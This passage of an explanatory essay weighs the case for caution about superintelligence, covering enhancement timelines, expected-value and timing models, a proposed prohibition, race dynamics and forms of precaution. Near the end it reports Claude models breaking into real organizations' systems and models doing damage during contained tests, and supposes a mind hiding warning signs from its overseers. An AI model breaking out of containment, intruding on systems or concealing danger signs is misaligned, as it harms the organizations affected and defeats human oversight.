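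Some diseases come from a single faulty gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each genetic edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 300 edits. Even if each edit had a 99 percent chance of working without causing damage, the chance that all 300 would do so is about 5 percent.

Scientists would also have to know which variants to edit. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that almost all the variants in such scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function. A variant may predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it with another variant that affects intelligence. Such a variant is good enough for choosing between embryos, but editing it would achieve nothing.

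The law on embryo selection by polygenic score differs between countries. Ishii reports that the United Kingdom has declared it unlawful, partly because scientific evidence does not support it. The United States has no specific regulation, and some clinics there already offer the method. Porneso quotes a December 2025 statement by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine that the evidence did not support the method's accuracy, safety or clinical value. But the society's opinions do not bind clinics.

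### Would it come in time?

Millidge estimates that strong genetic enhancement is 15 to 30 years away from large-scale use. The enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve any problems. He puts the total at 40 to 50 years, or roughly 2065 to 2075. By comparison, he says, ten years already counts as a long timeline for AI.

Part of the delay Millidge expects comes from the scale he imagines. At an assumed $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million enhanced people annually, so he includes artificial wombs among the technologies required. Yudkowsky and Soares want something more like a large research team, whose members could be born from ordinary pregnancies. A comment on Benson-Tilsen's second essay suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. Even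 on that schedule, the first enhanced adults would not start work until about 2051 to 2056.

AI is improving much faster than that, as the research agents and mathematical results of 2026 show. A child conceived on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof will turn 20 in 2047.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would be faster. In *FAQ*, a set of answers to the objection that AI is coming too soon, he points out that billions of living people provide data on genes and intelligence, but nobody has comparable data on how to make an adult smarter. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and each experiment might take months or years. He would still consider joining a very large, well-funded project to enhance adults, if one existed.

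Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI capable of taking over the world, came within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He argues that today's models got most of their abilities by copying what humans had worked out, and are still much worse at forming good new concepts. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this argument, because no human had written the proofs for a model to copy. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answers.

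Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that somebody builds such an AI, if nobody has already. The table shows how likely enhanced researchers are to arrive first if they take 25 years, as in a fast programme, or 45 years, as Millidge estimates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | None within 25 years | None within 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 64% |
| 5% | 28% | 10% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.004% |

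At a yearly chance of 10 percent, the enhanced researchers would almost certainly be too late. A halt that cut the chance to 1 percent a year would give them better than even odds of finishing in time, even on Millidge's timetable. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt must come first because they don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, and they think a large group of these researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment.

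By Benson-Tilsen's own calculation, an early start could still be worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, a solution after 40 years instead of 50 lowers the total risk by about five percentage points. If it is 10 percent, the reduction is about one point, which he still considers very valuable. Both figures assume that the enhanced researchers would succeed and would not speed up AI in the meantime.

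He also argues that a halt needs a purpose, because it would probably not last forever. If nobody made progress during the halt, the world would be in much the same danger when it ended. Enhancement is one possible use of that time, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend exploring several others. They add that people who dislike human enhancement can still support the halt and argue about enhancement later.

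## Does the uncertainty justify caution?

A halt on frontier AI would give enhanced researchers, or anyone else, more time to work on safety, but it would also delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. Similarly, if the enhanced woman isn't sped up, people might die of diseases she could have cured. Many people would accept such losses without believing that disaster is likely, because they think caution is sensible when nobody knows what will happen.

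The argument for caution has four parts. The stakes are large, because a mind far more capable than everyone else could do enormous good or enormous harm. We know little about how likely either is. Some of the harm would be irreversible. And by waiting, we may learn how to lower the risk, or that we shouldn't go ahead at all. The last two parts are essential, because if people could undo any mistake, they could just try the change and see, and if they learned nothing by waiting, they would only postpone the same gamble.

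### When is the gamble worth taking?

Let *B* be the benefit if the change goes well, *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of going ahead, meaning the average outcome weighted by probability, is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

This is positive as long as *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 100 and *L* is 1,000, going ahead breaks even when *p* is 100/1,100, or about 9.1 percent. These numbers are made up, and only the ratio between them affects the break-even point.

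That threshold compares going ahead now with never going ahead. People could also wait. Suppose waiting would lower the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, but forgo benefits worth *c*. Waiting is better than going ahead now if

(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *c*

For example, suppose the risk is 8 percent now and would be 4 percent after ten years of research. Going ahead now has an expected value of 12, so it is better than never going ahead. Halving the risk would raise the expected value by 44, so waiting is better still unless the delay loses more than 44 percent of the whole benefit. If the research would leave the risk at 8 percent, waiting gains nothing.

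The answer is very sensitive to *L*. The table keeps *B* at 100.

| Loss from catastrophe (*L*) | Break-even probability | Value of removing one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 101 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |

When *L* is 10,000, removing one percentage point of risk is worth more than the whole benefit. Someone who counts all the future people whom extinction would keep from existing might choose a much larger *L*, and almost any delay would then seem worthwhile. But a huge *L* is also a reason to hurry if an engineered plague might kill everyone during the delay and a superintelligence could prevent it.

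Ignorance by itself isn't a reason for caution either. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, the average is 10 percent, and going ahead has the same expected value, −10, as if we knew the risk was 10 percent. Waiting is attractive because we might learn the real risk. If research could reveal it, people would go ahead at 1 percent, for an expected value of 89, and refuse at 19 percent, for 0. The average is 44.5, so learning the risk would justify a long wait even if the research made nothing safer.

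A weak test helps far less. Suppose minds with a 19 percent risk fail the test 19 percent of the time and those with a 1 percent risk fail it 1 percent of the time. A single pass then lowers the estimated risk only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, which is at best enough to break even. An interview in which the enhanced woman seemed perfectly kind might be about as informative as this test.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

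Persson and Savulescu, who want to improve people's morals as well as their intelligence, gave a reason in 2008 to expect losses to be larger than benefits. The bioethicist John Harris quotes their argument before criticizing it (*Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, 2010). They argued that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows smaller and smaller groups to harm millions of people, for instance with biological weapons, and among billions of people a few are bound to want to. Preventing this would take a great deal of moral enhancement, and nobody will soon know how to provide it. Until somebody does, they argued, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem. They concluded that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever becomes safe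 and effective.

Suppose that everyone with the means to cause a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so each year. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 percent a year. If a million people have them, a catastrophe is practically certain each year. Moral enhancement would have to make each of the million about a thousand times less dangerous to bring the risk back to 10 percent.

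Harris rejects the claim that it is easier to do harm than good. Persson and Savulescu cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within a couple of minutes, and said that people almost never get to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and that vaccines have saved millions of people. He adds that incompetent people can also cause disasters, and that better morals would not stop them. His most important objection is to delay, because people die every day from causes that faster science might have prevented. He also thinks that education and better reasoning are the only proven ways of improving morals, and that there is no virtue in doing right if you aren't free to do wrong.

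Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that it is easier to cause harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but never get the chance to save that many, because a rescuer can act only when somebody is already in danger. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card because it needs nearly all of them to stand. In the extreme case, someone could cause what they call "Ultimate Harm" by making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but nobody could guarantee that such life will continue forever.

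Persson and Savulescu also deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They would pursue it alongside moral enhancement, since scientists may need it to discover how moral enhancement works. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese object on the same grounds, arguing that opposing cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu consider urgent.

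Persson and Savulescu are right that one person can usually do harm more easily than good. But far more people are trying to help than to cause a catastrophe, so more ability would not necessarily make the world worse overall. Their argument is also about giving more power to many people, a few of whom are malicious, whereas the enhanced woman is one person, whom others could choose for her good character. She would be dangerous mainly because nobody could make up for her mistakes if that character changed.

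### What would a delay cost people now alive?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to measure the harm of delay. He compares developing superintelligence to the choice of a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

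He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If a superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years. They would gain 1,360 years if it went well and lose 40 in a catastrophe. Going ahead now would therefore increase life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below 1,360/1,400, or 97.1 percent. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

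Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
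| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If research doesn't reduce the risk, launching immediately is the best choice in the model even at an 80 percent risk of killing everyone, because nobody gains by waiting. Waiting longer becomes better if people care less about years in the distant future. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, valuing each year 3 percent less than the one before changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

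The model behind this table sets the death rate too high. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 years left. The real rate is less than 0.8 percent, or about 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), because most people are not close to death. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. With the real death rate, that threshold drops to about 6 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best wait is then roughly ten years instead of eight months.

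The results also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he says the best timing overall would also depend on other important factors. In 2003 he showed that if delays make extinction less likely, even very long ones can be worthwhile for someone who also cares about future generations.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes that wider view. In this model, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety research would remove more risk than the year's other dangers would add. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and research again lowers the AI risk by a tenth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable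 gamble for humanity, and warned that it makes sense for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until somebody can build AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. But he doesn't think his models justify any particular policy. *Full speed ahead*, a reply by a 58-year-old author, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At that age, the author should gain more than most people from an early cure for ageing, but worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

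### Does the case for human-level AI carry over?

Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be immensely useful. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 paper from Stellenbosch University, questions this. It accepts that there are good reasons to build AI that matches people at most tasks, since such AI could take over dangerous and dull work, and that these reasons might justify some risk. But it denies that they apply to a superintelligence.

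On this view, intelligence has many dimensions. Bats and caterpillars each have the abilities they need, and more of some other ability might be useless to them or even harmful. A machine at the limit of every dimension might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with anything urgent. A more limited superintelligence would be easier to build but might lack the abilities that matter. Solving problems such as climate change also requires huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests, and even an optimal plan wouldn't help if they refused to follow it.

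The main concern in the Stellenbosch paper is AI companies' use of energy and water. Some enthusiasts would accept more climate damage now in the hope that a superintelligence will repair it later, and the paper calls that risk unacceptable.

The paper cites language models' surprising failures as a reason to think superintelligence is far away. That argument is weaker now that Alpöge has used a language model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's models have solved many other open problems. The paper's point about cooperation is stronger, because a machine that can prove theorems may not be able to persuade governments to cut emissions.

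The paper also suggests correcting the calculation to count only the benefits that superintelligence adds to those of less capable AI. If human-level AI could eventually deliver 80 of the 100 units more safely, *B* is 20, and the break-even probability falls from 9.1 percent to about 2 percent. Bostrom's figures would also change if less capable AI could do much of the medical research. He accepts that if ageing were about to slow dramatically without AGI, it might be best to wait 50 years.

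### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released a Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon.

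The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, describes the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. He says it is not a ban in the usual sense. The institute still wants companies to build AI tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy. Part of the argument, as in the Stellenbosch paper, is that people can get much of the benefit without the greatest risk.

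Requiring scientific consensus is meant to ensure that the risk is low, while requiring public support would give people a say in whether their lives are put at risk. Otherwise, a developer with a great deal to gain could choose a level of risk that others would refuse. The same applies to the enhanced woman, because her consent covers only the danger to herself, and her neighbours could also be harmed.

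Both conditions are vague because the statement does not specify how much agreement counts as broad or how small a risk counts as safe. If Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most from a finished system, a prohibition might also keep them from gathering the evidence they need to lift it.

Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the current pace of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95 percent don't want a race to superintelligence, but some of them may be undecided or may want a regulated race.

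### What if others do not wait?

Waiting is less useful if someone else launches first. Suppose a careful developer could launch now at an 8 percent risk or wait and launch at 4 percent. If the developer waits, a careless rival may launch first at 12 percent. Waiting lowers the overall risk only if the chance of the rival launching first is below 50 percent. Each developer may think of itself as the careful one, so this reasoning can lead all of them to hurry.

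A pause could backfire in other ways. Bostrom warns that AI development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Researchers might keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous once the pause ended. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it matters. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

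Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the timing of superintelligence. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly and will set the pace of that transformation. In their view, some of AI's strongest critics wrongly assume, as its greatest enthusiasts do, that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

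Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic but want to ask how to make testing faster. They would reform institutions rather than preserve them as they are, and they object to people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

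They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence and call societal resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience means being able to withstand attacks and accidents, for example with hospitals that keep working when their computers fail. It protects people even if a rival refuses to wait. If better defences could contain half of the failures that would otherwise become catastrophes, the risk from the careless rival's launch would fall from 12 percent to 6 percent.

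Resilience is valuable under almost any forecast, and it would have helped the hospital, bank and tax office that came to depend on the enhanced woman's software. It is less reassuring against a mind that can study each defence and plan around it. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that such a mind is not close. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. But the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly because newer models may do better.

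### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer a stranger objection. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks you for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. You shouldn't give it to her, because it will help her climb higher without preventing the fall. A fall from four feet may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

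They apply this to AI with four premises: (1) a serious safety failure will happen at some point; (2) the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be; (3) safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful; and (4) if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it. Together, these premises imply that we shouldn't make AI safer. They present the argument as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false.

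Safety work can increase expected damage even when it makes failure less likely each year. Suppose a failure would do 1 unit of damage this year, 2 next year, 4 the year after, and so on. If AI has a 75 percent chance of failing each year, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.5 units. If safety work lowers the yearly chance to 60 percent, the expected damage doubles to 3 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

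Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure is not certain. Others propose mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, as a net would for a falling climber. Holists consider more than the first failure. They may argue that people would learn from it or that the benefits of AI outweigh it.

They doubt the optimist for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Causing damage takes less precision than achieving near-perfect safety. Even if AI strengthens both defence and attack, the attackers will sometimes be ahead, and a brief lead may be enough. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but a failure isn't certain just because some risk remains every year. For example, if the chance of failure is 10 percent this year and halves every year, there is about an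 81 percent chance that no failure ever happens.

The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure. Techniques that make AI reliable enough to sell may lead companies to build something more powerful, just as chalk helps the climber go higher. A limit on how powerful AI may become is more like persuading her to come down. It reduces the damage a failure would do, so the argument gives no reason to oppose it and, if failure really is certain, gives a strong reason to support it.

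People can also learn from small failures. After Claude models broke into real organizations' systems in 2026, Anthropic improved its monitoring. This supports the holist only as long as failures stay small enough to learn from.

### Four forms of caution

People who agree that caution is justified may still disagree about which precautions to take. They could take small steps, make sure they can reverse each one, limit what the new mind may do, or stop temporarily.

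| Form of caution | For the enhanced woman | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Double her speed, then watch how she behaves before doubling it again | Build slightly more capable systems, with long tests in between |
| Reversible steps | Keep a switch that returns her to ordinary speed | Keep the ability to shut the system down and do without it |
| Limits on autonomy | Let her give advice but not act on it | Require human approval for important actions |
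| Moratorium | Leave her as she is until there is good evidence of safety | Stop building more capable systems for a set time or until certain conditions hold |

Small steps help only if dangers show some warning signs. Ten doublings, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, have a total risk of 9.6 percent, and a single leap with that risk would be no worse. If people noticed four out of five dangers in time to stop, the total would fall to about 2 percent. Small steps also avoid the sudden jump that Bostrom fears could follow a long pause. However, at one of the steps a mind might become able to hide the warning signs, and it would then seem safer while becoming more dangerous.

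Reversible steps can change the calculation more than any other form of caution. If people could always undo the change after losing only 50 units, and *B* were 100, going ahead would break even at a 67 percent chance of trouble. If the reversal failed one time in ten and people then lost the full 1,000, the average loss would be 145 and the threshold would drop to 41 percent. Turning the woman's speed back down would not undo what she had already invented or published, and it might become too disruptive once other people relied on her work.

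*Limits on autonomy* give up some of the benefit. If the woman could only advise, perhaps 80 percent of her value would be lost, but the risk might fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the expected value would rise from −10 to about 10. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that such limits may defeat their purpose, because a mind that can solve problems we can't has to be free to set its own goals. Competitors also have a reason to loosen the limits, because waiting for approval slows them down.

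*A moratorium* is the only one of the four that would help if the first serious failure came without warning and nobody could undo it. Its side effects depend on who imposes it. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it would end on its own when a competitor caught up. But the leading developers are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military. An international prohibition would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of central control. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

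The timing of a moratorium matters as much as its length. Bostrom wants the pause to come late, when there is a finished system to study, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop well before anyone can build one. A late pause is better if researchers can examine the system safely. That became harder to assume in 2026, when Anthropic's models did damage during tests that were supposed to keep them away from the real world.
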